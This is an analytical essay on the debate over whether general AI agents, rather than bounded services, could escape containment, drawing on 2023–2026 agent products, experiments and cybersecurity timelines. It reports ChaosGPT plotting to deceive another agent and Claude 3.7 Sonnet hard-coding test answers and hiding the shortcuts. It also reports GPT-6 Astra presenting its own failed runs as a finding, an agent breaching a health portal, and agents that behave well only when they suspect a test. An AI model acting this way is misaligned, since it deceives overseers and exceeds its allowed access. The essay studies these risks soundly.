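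Mowshowitz took it as settled that people would turn every model into an agent, so he argued that they had better start while the models were weak. Otherwise agents might first appear when models are already very strong, with no earlier accidents to learn from. He called this danger an "agent overhang". The argument is sensible, but early accidents help only if they are serious enough for people to notice and they lead somebody to prepare.

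### ChaosGPT and its nineteen followers

Auto-GPT normally needed its user's approval for each action. Its "continuous" mode removed that step and came with a warning that it was potentially dangerous. Within days of the program's release, an anonymous YouTube user turned continuous mode on and made a series of videos about the resulting agent, ChaosGPT. According to Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To "Destroy Humanity"* (2023), the user had wondered whether ChatGPT could destroy humanity. The AI news site The Decoder reported that ChaosGPT was a modified Auto-GPT that ran GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, and that its instructions gave it the character of a destructive, power-hungry and manipulative AI.

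Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) describes ChaosGPT, an AI agent whose goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961. It then planned to tweet about the bomb to attract like-minded followers. It started a second agent to do more research, but that agent replied that it was concerned only with peace. ChaosGPT generated a plan to deceive the second agent into ignoring its instructions, and when this failed it went back to searching Google. When Vice published its article, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

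ChaosGPT had the open-ended goals of a general agent and permission to pursue them for as long as it ran, but it had almost none of a general agent's ability. Its builder therefore resembles the hobbyist who fits the motive premise but not the harm premise.

ChaosGPT is limited evidence even of motive. Its builder seems to have wanted an entertaining video, and may have felt free to make it because GPT-3.5 was obviously incapable of the task. Someone who tells a feeble program to end the world as a joke might refuse to start one that could do it. But anyone with access to the API could run Auto-GPT, and within days someone gave it about the worst goals available. Mowshowitz expected this to be typical, and added that many more people would cause trouble with well-meant instructions such as "stop climate change". Chef-GPT is better evidence than ChaosGPT for the weaker claim that somebody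 will start an agent with open-ended goals, because its users had an ordinary reason to want it.

The ChaosGPT episode offers almost no evidence about containment, because it did not test a superintelligent-level agent against prepared defences. Nobody had to defend against ChaosGPT, and the only resistance came from another copy of a language model, which declined to help. ChaosGPT did depend on a service that its builder did not control. OpenAI had given the power to cut off misuse as a reason for renting out its models instead of publishing them, so it could have ended the experiment by closing one account. A developer cannot cut off access this way once people can download a model and run it themselves.

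### What Drexler revised in 2023

By 2023, someone assembling a general agent could rent one language model and prompt it to be the planner, the executor and the critic. These parts were also easy to connect because they all exchanged plain English. In 2019, it was natural to expect that the assembler would have to find many narrow services and make them work together.

Drexler had pictured specialised systems that provide specialised services. In his 2023 retrospective on his report, he acknowledged that language models had developed very differently from what he expected. He gave up part of his argument that an agent merely hides the complexity of many services, writing that language models undercut it "significantly (but not decisively)". A single training process had produced a broad range of skills without engineers having to integrate them by hand.

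He also wrote that general agentic systems might be "more directly accessible than previously thought", and that "their development seems likely". He had already predicted in 2019 that somebody would build AGI unless others prevented it, so the new concession is mainly about difficulty. If agents are easier to build, they may not need the conceptual breakthroughs he had expected, and Dai has more reason to doubt that there will be a long delay between services and agents.

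Language models also complicated Drexler's claim about goals. In 2019 he argued that a system can be highly intelligent without pursuing long-term goals, and models trained only to predict text seemed to confirm this. But he noted that these models can play the part of a system with goals, including one that proposes world conquest, and that a model that plays the part well enough has become such a system. ChaosGPT got its character from a few sentences of instructions, so its owner did not need to train a power-seeking AI or wait for one to emerge.

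Drexler kept most of his other claims. He thought the services model fitted the world of 2023 quite well, since people were using general models for bounded jobs such as translation, summaries and writing code. He argued that generality makes it easier to specialise. Developers were already using language models to produce training data for other models, without any system having to rewrite itself. He also noted that these models had acquired broad knowledge of the world with little or no training that involved taking actions. This partly answers Alexander's worry about training reasoners in simulated worlds.

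Drexler still knew of "no persuasive argument for the superior value" of powerful unitary agents. He attributed the continued interest in them to inertia, a habit of imagining AI as a person, and bragging rights. People do build dangerous things for such poor reasons, and the research groups he had in mind have plenty of money. He expected the most versatile services to do the same work as well-behaved general agents while remaining easier to direct and monitor. A customer might then see little difference between the two, which supports Drexler's case that nobody needs the agent but also makes it harder to tell when someone has one.

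Ngo's view held up better on one point. He had predicted that it would be cheaper to build the common faculties once than separately for every service, and developers did roughly that with GPT-3 and GPT-4. But people still mostly bought bounded services, as Drexler had predicted.

Drexler's retrospective does not revisit the containment plan, which is in section 32 of his report. He skipped sections 26 to 37 as outside his focus or too broad to summarise, so he did not say whether agents that are easier to build would leave the defenders enough time.

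### Barak's forklift

In May 2023, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, offered a reason to think that an agent built on a language model would have no great advantage over everyone else. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (Barak 2023), a post on his blog Windows on Theory, he observes that he is much weaker than a champion strongwoman who can carry 300 kilograms, but that he and a forklift together are stronger than she is. That strength belongs to the combined system, and anyone can gain it by using a forklift. Barak thinks of a language model as a forklift for intelligence. It has no goals to pursue, but a person or an AI agent can use its abilities.

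In the discussion below the post, Barak estimated that training the text predictor accounts for 99.9 percent of the computing behind a system such as GPT-3.5, and that a small amount of further training and prompting turns it into a chatbot or an agent that trades shares. He argued that developers could not reverse these proportions, because training takes trillions of small adjustments and a system that had to act and wait for a result before each one would never finish. Branwen had argued that systems learn better by acting. Barak accepted that agents are useful and that people will build them, not always with a human in the loop, but he expected most of their intelligence to come from prediction on fixed data.

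Barak concluded that if many agents can use the same model, a world of many competing agents is more likely than one dominated by a single agent. He said this world would be different, but not necessarily safer. His conclusion fits Drexler's distinction between having a great capability and having a monopoly on it. A rogue agent that rents the same model as banks, police forces and power companies cannot gain an advantage over them from the model.

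A commenter replied that a system trained to predict text "can very easily be turned into an agent", as Auto-GPT had shown, and that competition would push people to do so. Barak did not disagree. The commenter also suspected that the 99.9 percent figure implied less than Barak thought. This seems right, because the share of computing measures where a system's abilities came from, not what the system does with them. The last 0.1 percent can include the part that sets its goals. The figure also describes models of 2023, and it would fall if developers used much more computing to train models to act.

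The same figure makes it easier to satisfy the objection's premise that someone will have the means to build an agent. If a model costs $100 million to train and costs follow Barak's proportions, turning it into an agent costs about $100,000. That is far more than most jokers could afford, but well within reach of a small company or a determined group. BabyAGI cost much less because it needed no training. Barak's argument therefore implies that agents are cheap to build and, for the same reason, unlikely to overpower a world in which everyone else can build them too.

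The argument does not cover the organisation that trained the model. A laboratory can use its newest model for months before renting it out, and during that time an agent built on it would have abilities that nobody else could hire.

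## 2024 to 2026: Whether general agents outperform composed services

In 2023 anyone who wanted an agent had to assemble one around a rented language model, and the agent usually lost track of its task. By 2026 agents had become a main product of the leading AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft, xAI and Google also promoted agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), lists these announcements and attributes them to demand from users and excitement among investors.

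That seems to count against Drexler's view that general agents would offer little that services did not, although most of what the companies sell meets his definition of a service. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model that came out around the start of September 2026, advertises help with filling in forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar, and installing and testing software. Each of these jobs has an end point, but one model now does them all, and faster than its predecessors. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes.

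Use of AI agents has grown quickly. Anthropic reports that coding agents now work on more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as they did in late 2025, and that users of its own coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of AI agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models. If that many existed and one in a million had an open-ended goal, there would be nearly 2,000 such agents, though agents on cheap models would probably lack the ability that the harm premise requires.

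### How much freedom people give their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes in unusual detail how people supervise agents. The company analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. It defined an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages.

Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds at a stretch before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one stretch in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth, without a jump at each new model, and Anthropic concluded that users were giving the models less freedom than the models could already handle.

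Users also changed how they supervised as they gained experience. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned this off completely in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers. They had stopped approving every action and instead intervened when something went wrong.

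Branwen's argument about waiting for a human predicts this pattern. Approving three steps takes little time, but approving three hundred takes up most of the time the agent saves. Among customers who build their own products on Claude, a person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code. The figure fell to 67 percent on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws, even though a reviewer would have had more to check.

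People evidently want systems that act without approval, but the same data contain much less evidence that they want systems with open-ended goals. About 73 percent of the customers' agent actions appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. The closest example to Branwen's money pump was a cluster of actions in which agents traded cryptocurrencies for profit. This cluster scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

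These figures come from one company, and Claude did the classifying. Nearly half of the customers' agent actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo. The figures also predate the models of late 2026, so people may well have relaxed their supervision further since.

### Two thirds of the work

More freedom is useful only if an agent can do the whole job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could do its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

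*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the task requirements on average. An employee who met 65 percent of them would have to redo the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a graph too cluttered to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch's style to follow.

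Models did better when the task was clearly defined, as in coding and data analysis. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks is reasonable in a test of what remains to automate, but it means the average score understates how much of the work AI already does.

In November Epoch tried again with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that ranked highest on its index of general capability. A high score on general tests therefore does not mean that an agent can do a particular job alone.

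The same gap appears in freelance work, where it is closing. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a paid project, such as an architectural drawing or a video animation, at least as well as the professional who originally did it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects when the index began, and that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, did so on 15.8 percent. The newer agents also had better scaffolds, so the gain is not due to the model alone.

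These tests bear on Ngo's story of the executive whom the company no longer needs. An agent that runs a business for years has to notice when its own experiment has gone wrong and decide which results matter, and the models in Epoch's tests were weak at both. For now, this gives buyers a reason to order small jobs and check each one. That reason will disappear if agents learn to do the checking, and progress on freelance projects suggests it may not last long.

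### An agent that works overnight

Some people already want an agent that does more than a series of small jobs. Pawel Jozefiak (2026) describes a home-built personal agent that works while its owner sleeps in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*. Claude Fable directs the work, and smaller models do most of it. OpenClaw, a free open-source program that spread quickly in early 2026, is a ready-made agent of this kind that people can run on their own computers.

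The builders of Auto-GPT and BabyAGI had similar motives in 2023, but their agents rarely finished anything. In 2026, enthusiasts get real work from their agents. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, an essay in his newsletter, Jack Clark describes setting several agents to research questions before a hike. They read thousands of papers while he walked, and he estimated that each of their reports would have taken him about a week. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he is not a typical customer, but the preferences of people like him shape what a leading laboratory builds.

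Clark's agents had bounded assignments. One produced charts of solar panel prices, and another studied why people came to accept seatbelts. But he felt guilty when they had nothing to do, and he planned to build "lieutenant agents" that would hand out work while he slept. He expected future agents to be "guided by some ever higher level impression of my personality and goals" rather than by specific assignments.

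An agent that works from an impression of its owner's goals has no natural stopping point. Clark did not want to build anything dangerous, and each step he describes would save him some trouble. His essay is therefore better evidence for the motive premise than ChaosGPT was. It shows that a busy person may find it tiresome to keep thinking of tasks for AI services, but not that a general agent would outperform well-organised services.

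### One agent or a team

Jozefiak's agent divides its work among several models. Researchers have run controlled experiments to test whether such a division helps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons and covers 260 combinations of model, task set and team design.

The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program combines their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out the work and reviews the results. Members of a decentralised team debate with one another, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and some direct discussion between members. All five setups had the same tools, prompts and total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. The models ranged from small ones to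 GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The results varied widely. The table gives the single agent's success rate on each set of tasks, and how far above or below it the best and worst teams scored, as a percentage of that rate.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
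| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Across all the tasks and team designs, teams performed about as well as single agents, with an average change of −0.3 percent. Whether a team helped depended mainly on whether the work divided naturally into separate parts. To analyse a company, one agent can read the news, another the official filings and a third the reports on its operations, and a coordinator can then combine what they find. A single agent had to work through these sources in turn and did not get far with any of them.

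Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, put the stone in the grid and craft the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, although looking it up is instant, and another to check the stock, although everyone could see it. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages among the agents used up the budget.

A hybrid team of agents took more turns than a single agent, which left fewer tokens for each turn under a fixed budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, so a budget of 4,800 tokens allowed about 670 per turn. A hybrid team took 44.3 turns, which allowed about 110. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the growth in turns, 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724 for *n* agents. By that formula, ten agents would need about 157 turns and have about 30 tokens for each, roughly the length of one sentence.

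The formula extrapolates beyond its data, and a direct test gave a milder result. In teams of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. A fixed budget makes the experiment fair, but buyers can spend more. A bank that needs an analysis by morning may be willing to pay five times as much for a team that works in parallel. The budget in these experiments was also tiny compared with the 45-minute stretches in Anthropic's data.

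### Whether better models need less help

Kim and colleagues also concluded from their results that once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45 percent of the tasks in a set, adding agents tends to lower performance, because there is less room for improvement and coordination still takes effort. If this rule holds generally, teams will lose their advantage on any given task as models improve. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Gao and colleagues, which found that the benefit of teams shrinks with better models.

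The rule fits the software and Minecraft results, and it agreed with 15 of the 16 pairings of AI model and task set in the two sets on software repair and the command line. It fails on office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 62.9 percent of the time but a decentralised team did slightly better. The statistical support is also weaker than an exact threshold suggests, because with only six sets of tasks, the term in the statistical model that links the number of agents to the single agent's success is not reliably different from zero once the analysis allows for similarities within each set.

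Even if the rule is sound, it does not mean that teams of agents will disappear. Shah observed in the earlier debate that people respond to better systems by finding harder tasks, and those tasks may again be too much for one agent. In financial analysis, the gain came when the single agent succeeded 34.9 percent of the time. An agent that could analyse one company perfectly might need help again with a whole industry.

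*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens groups of agents used to build applications. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while total use rose throughout. For example, if one agent used 300 units and each of eight used 200, the average would fall by a third, but the total would grow from 300 to 1,600. The experiment therefore helps a manager who has already decided to use a team, but it does little to show whether using a team was a good idea.

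### Copies of one general model

In most of these teams, every member was the same general model with different instructions, so the financial result is not a victory for Drexler, nor is the Minecraft result one for his critics. The agent that read official filings could also have written a poem or repaired a program. When such a team wins, the division of labour has helped, but narrow services haven't beaten a general system. Ngo had expected it to be cheaper to train common abilities once and use them everywhere, and a team of copies reuses abilities in this way.

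Kim and colleagues tested teams that mixed weaker and stronger models on the web research tasks. Across 13 combinations, centralised mixed teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams made up only of the strong model. In one exception, a weak Claude model coordinating strong ones succeeded 42 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for a team of strong Claude models. Mixed teams that debated did 2 points better than strong-only teams, mostly because of their strongest member. For every company's models, strong workers mattered more than a strong coordinator.

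That last result is mildly encouraging for services, because if the coordinator doesn't have to be the most capable part, its owner could choose a simpler one that is easier to inspect. But the workers were still general models rather than specialists, even if they were small. Nobody in these experiments trained one system only to read financial filings and another only to value companies, then compared the pair with a single general model at the same total cost of training and use.

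The single agents do not represent general agents very well either. Each was a task-focused agent with one task, a limited number of turns and no reason to continue afterwards, so the experiments compared two ways of delivering a service. A general agent with an open-ended goal would have to run for months, keep its own accounts and decide what to do next, and its advantages, if any, might show only then. Such an experiment would be expensive, and a careful researcher might hesitate to run it with a very capable model.

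### A pool of resources or a driven agent

Drexler sees the new products as support for his model. In his paper *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he calls the state of the art "a pool of resources, not a creature" and writes that systems made of many components "have become dominant". Developers copy models, combine them and give them thousands of different roles.

He compares this with how large institutions work. When people sent spacecraft to the Moon, nobody understood the whole project, and no single agent controlled it. AI systems would divide the work much as they do in his open agency model, and people would choose among the plans. He can now cite systems that companies have already built.

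This is a largely accurate description of how people assemble AI systems. Claude Code can start subsidiary agents, Jozefiak's agent directs smaller models, and Epoch automates a chart without handing over the research. But Drexler's argument depends on the whole system staying bounded, and a division of labour does not guarantee that. A company has departments with budgets and deadlines, yet it can pursue profit for a century. In Drexler's account, the limits come from the people who choose the plans. Claude Code's users, however, approve fewer individual steps as they gain experience, and Clark looks forward to agents that need fewer instructions.

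Drexler also stretches the word "specialized". He introduced the June 2025 post *Orchestrating Intelligence* by remarking that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". That may be a useful way to think about a coordinator, but if a system that can do almost anything counts as a specialist because it coordinates others, no future system could be general enough to be evidence against his view.

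He grants in the paper that unified agents "may be developed". The objection depends on people still wanting one after services have become very good, and he leaves open when they would. Some people plausibly would. A fund manager might need faster reactions than any institution can give, and a founder might have an ambition too vague to break into tasks. A criminal would prefer not to have planners, reviewers and monitors from other companies looking at the plan.

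Yudkowsky and Soares expect the opposite from the same products. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that companies grow AI systems by training and cannot simply decide that the result will be docile. On this view, training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven and more like an agent, even if the customer only wanted a service.

The argument depends on how strongly training rewards persistence. If a task has one obstacle, a system that gives up at an obstacle 10 percent of the time finishes 90 percent of the time, and a system that gives up 1 percent of the time finishes 99 percent of the time, so training rewards persistence only modestly. If a task has ten obstacles in a row, the first system finishes about 35 percent of the time and the second about 90 percent. Training therefore rewards persistence much more strongly on long tasks, which the companies now want their agents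 to do.

*Aren't AIs just tools?* gives examples of persistence that nobody asked for. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, sometimes made a program pass its tests by writing the expected answers into the code. Users reported that it also hid these shortcuts in other files. Anthropic did not want this behaviour, but training had rewarded solutions that passed the tests.

These cases show that a bounded task does not guarantee acceptable means, much as Dai argued about the plan to cure cancer, but they do not show that a system's goals outlast the task. Claude cheated to pass the tests, and there is no sign that it kept pursuing any goal once they had passed. A system might learn to pursue each task relentlessly and stop when it is done. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires persistence within tasks to develop into aims that carry over from one task to the next. They think this will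 happen in much more capable systems, but the products of 2025 and 2026 are compatible with either outcome.

### What would tell the two readings apart

Drexler and his critics disagree about whether developers can keep making an agent more capable while holding it to its task, and about what developers give up by restraining it. Both sides expect longer working times and higher sales, so neither trend will resolve the disagreement.

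An experiment could measure both. Researchers would give successive models the same long, difficult job, with a fixed budget and a clear instruction to stop. They would also leave something useful accessible but forbidden, such as a password to extra computers. Then they would count how often each model broke the limits or kept working after it should have stopped. Finally, they would train the models to respect the limits and measure how much their performance on the job fell.

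If Drexler is right, violations should become rarer as developers get better at their work, and training agents to avoid them should barely lower the success rate. A fall from 80 percent to 78 would hardly tempt anyone to buy the unrestrained version. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, violations should become more common or better hidden as the jobs get harder, and removing them should lower the success rate a lot. A fall from 80 percent to 50 would give every competitive company a reason to prefer the unrestrained version, and the motive premise would no longer depend on eccentrics.

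Existing evidence is mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's shortcuts fit the pessimistic reading, but Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains its models to ask when a request is ambiguous, and between August and December 2025 the agent's success rate on Anthropic's hardest internal tasks doubled while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Restraint and usefulness could therefore increase together, although in this case a person was there to answer the agent's questions.

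The experiment would become harder to interpret as models improved, because a capable agent might recognise the password as a test. A low count of violations could then mean either that the agent respects its limits or that it behaves well only when it suspects a test. Researchers would also need evidence from ordinary use, where the agent has less reason to suspect one.

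## 2025 to 2026: Whether defenders get enough time

Drexler's containment reply depends on whether defenders are ready when a rogue agent appears. Dai objected in 2019 that they might have almost no time to prepare, and nobody could measure that time then. By 2026 new abilities were spreading in two steps. First, a leading company sold access to a closed model and could cut off anyone who misused it. Some months later, another company released an open-weight model of about the same ability, which nobody could take back. Researchers have measured the interval between these steps, and it is the best available clue to how long defenders have to prepare.

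### How far open-weight models trail

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, a lag of about three months.

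The lag was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. It has grown every day since and will keep growing until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Raschka found that several earlier flagship models arrived two to six months late. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months on another general index between January and May 2026.

The lag was longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made the same kind of comparison using Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skill. The best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The comparison predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap may have changed since.

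The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a slightly shorter lag in July, using older models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched two open-weight models with similarly skilled closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The lag was larger on longer tasks, which is mildly reassuring because a rogue agent would have to keep working toward its goals for a long time.

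How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months where the questions are public, but at eight to ten months where they are private. Developers may have tuned their models to questions they could see. The gap also varies by skill. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding flaws in software, slightly above the 83.8 percent of Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78 percent. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, so at that point they could get nearly the best help available from a model that anyone could download, while the help attackers could get from the same model was still some way behind the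 best.

### From a model gap to a preparation window

A lag between models is only a rough estimate of the time before a dangerous agent appears. It measures how long an ability takes to spread, but nobody knows what level of ability makes an agent dangerous or what level is enough to build good defences.

Suppose that closed models become good enough to build the defences in January, and that open-weight models trail them by six months. If an agent becomes dangerous at that same level of capability, a builder who relies on open-weight models has to wait until July, so the defenders get six months, the same as the lag. If the dangerous level is higher and closed models reach it only in July, the builder has to wait until the following January, and the defenders get twelve months. If the dangerous level is lower and closed models had already passed it the previous October, open-weight models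 reach it in April, and the defenders get three months.

Some builders don't have to wait for an open-weight model. A laboratory can build an agent on its own newest model, a thief could steal such a model, and a customer could rent access to one and might go undetected. For them the lag is zero or close to it. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. That would lengthen the lag, but it would help defenders only if the companies let them use those models.

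To turn a published model into an agent, a user still needs a scaffold and the money for computers to run it on. These costs limit a hobbyist more than a company or a state, and they give defenders more time only against builders who can't afford them.

### A head start of five months

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual skill in finding and exploiting software flaws, to give the software industry time to prepare. Willison (2026) noted on 7 April that Anthropic had not released the model to the public. The company offered it only to selected organisations, under the name Project Glasswing.

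The website mythos.one names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with roughly 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company added about 150 more in June, in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

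Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months, but the first one arrived sooner. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said on 29 September that comparable models "have now arrived", and a US government centre had published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. The launch partners therefore had a head start of at most 163 days, a little over five months, and the June group had 107 days. Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of Z.ai, and the results on building attacks suggest that GLM-5.3 still trailed Anthropic's later models. However, the head start is close to what Epoch AI and AISI measured.

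Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had used the time to find more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May, and that several were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser. By October, the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

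### Finding a flaw and repairing it

Repairs have been much slower, at least where outsiders can follow them. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source programs, which anyone can read and use and which volunteers often maintain. The company publishes a running count of this part of the work. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
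| Possible flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Reports that went to the programs' maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, in some cases because they had asked for every report. About one report in eight had led to a patch.

AI models are finding possible software flaws faster than people can review them. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. In the next 25 days, the models found almost 9,000 more, and people reviewed roughly 400. At that pace, reviewing the rest would take several years, even if the models found nothing more.

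Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, drew a harsher conclusion. He counted only 217 fixes after seven months and argued that the project was overloading the maintainers it had promised to help (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis from a German site on AI, explains that his count differs from Anthropic's because he counted entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public register, while Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. It adds that neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products.

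Anthropic's higher figure is therefore the better count of open-source patches, and the project as a whole has achieved more than either figure indicates. But Garrity is right about the burden. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports through the project. He analysed 34 and found that 19 described no security flaw and six described real but minor ones.

Organisations that repair their own code can move much faster. In three weeks, business customers of another Anthropic product patched over 2,100 flaws, and Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they owned the code. Even in open-source programs, serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so they could keep up.

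### From a patch to protection

A patch protects a computer only after somebody installs it. The rating company Moody's found that this took a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days for others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The data date from February 2026, before Project Glasswing began, so organisations may have become faster since.

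Writing a patch takes two weeks and installing it takes 107 days, or roughly 121 days in total. The launch partners' head start of 163 days would leave about six weeks to find, check and report a flaw. For the June group, even if finding the flaw and writing the patch took no time, only half of the systems would have the patch when the head start ran out.

The first 107 days also cover only half of the systems. If each further 107 days halved the number still exposed, a quarter of all systems would remain exposed after seven months and an eighth after ten and a half. A lag of six or seven months would then be long enough to patch most systems, but intruders could still attack the rest.

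A published patch can even help attackers for a while, because it draws attention to the flaw it fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes research from October in which GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox after the developers had published fixes but before users had received them. Attackers were already quick. In *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, Pogorelec (2026) reports a finding by the security company Rapid7 that most defenders have about a week to respond, but they typically take three months.

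In October a wave of critical flaws became public, which people in the industry called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the moment when the risks of AI in cybersecurity began to materialise. He also thought the strain on emergency responders was a sign that the system was working, since more people and money were going into repairs. Moody's knew of no publicly documented campaign in which attackers had used AI agents on the scale of the accidents during the leading companies' own tests. So far, defenders have had too little time to finish their repairs, but no catastrophe has followed.

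Drexler expected superintelligent-level services to dramatically shorten the building time in the timing condition. AI has dramatically shortened the time it takes to find software flaws, but people still check the findings, release the patches and install them. Many partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches, and automatic checking and updating could save more time. But Project Glasswing resembles only one of Drexler's four measures, early deployment, and only for software. Sensors, stockpiles and physical defences would probably take longer.

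### Three months before the government knew

Defenders also need to know when something has gone wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

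The breach was an accident inside a leading company, not the rogue project that the objection describes. It matters because some defences, such as the emergency response that Alexander described in *Book Review*, begin only after someone raises an alarm. If a rogue agent needs six months to become powerful and the authorities hear about it after three, they have lost half the time they had to stop it.

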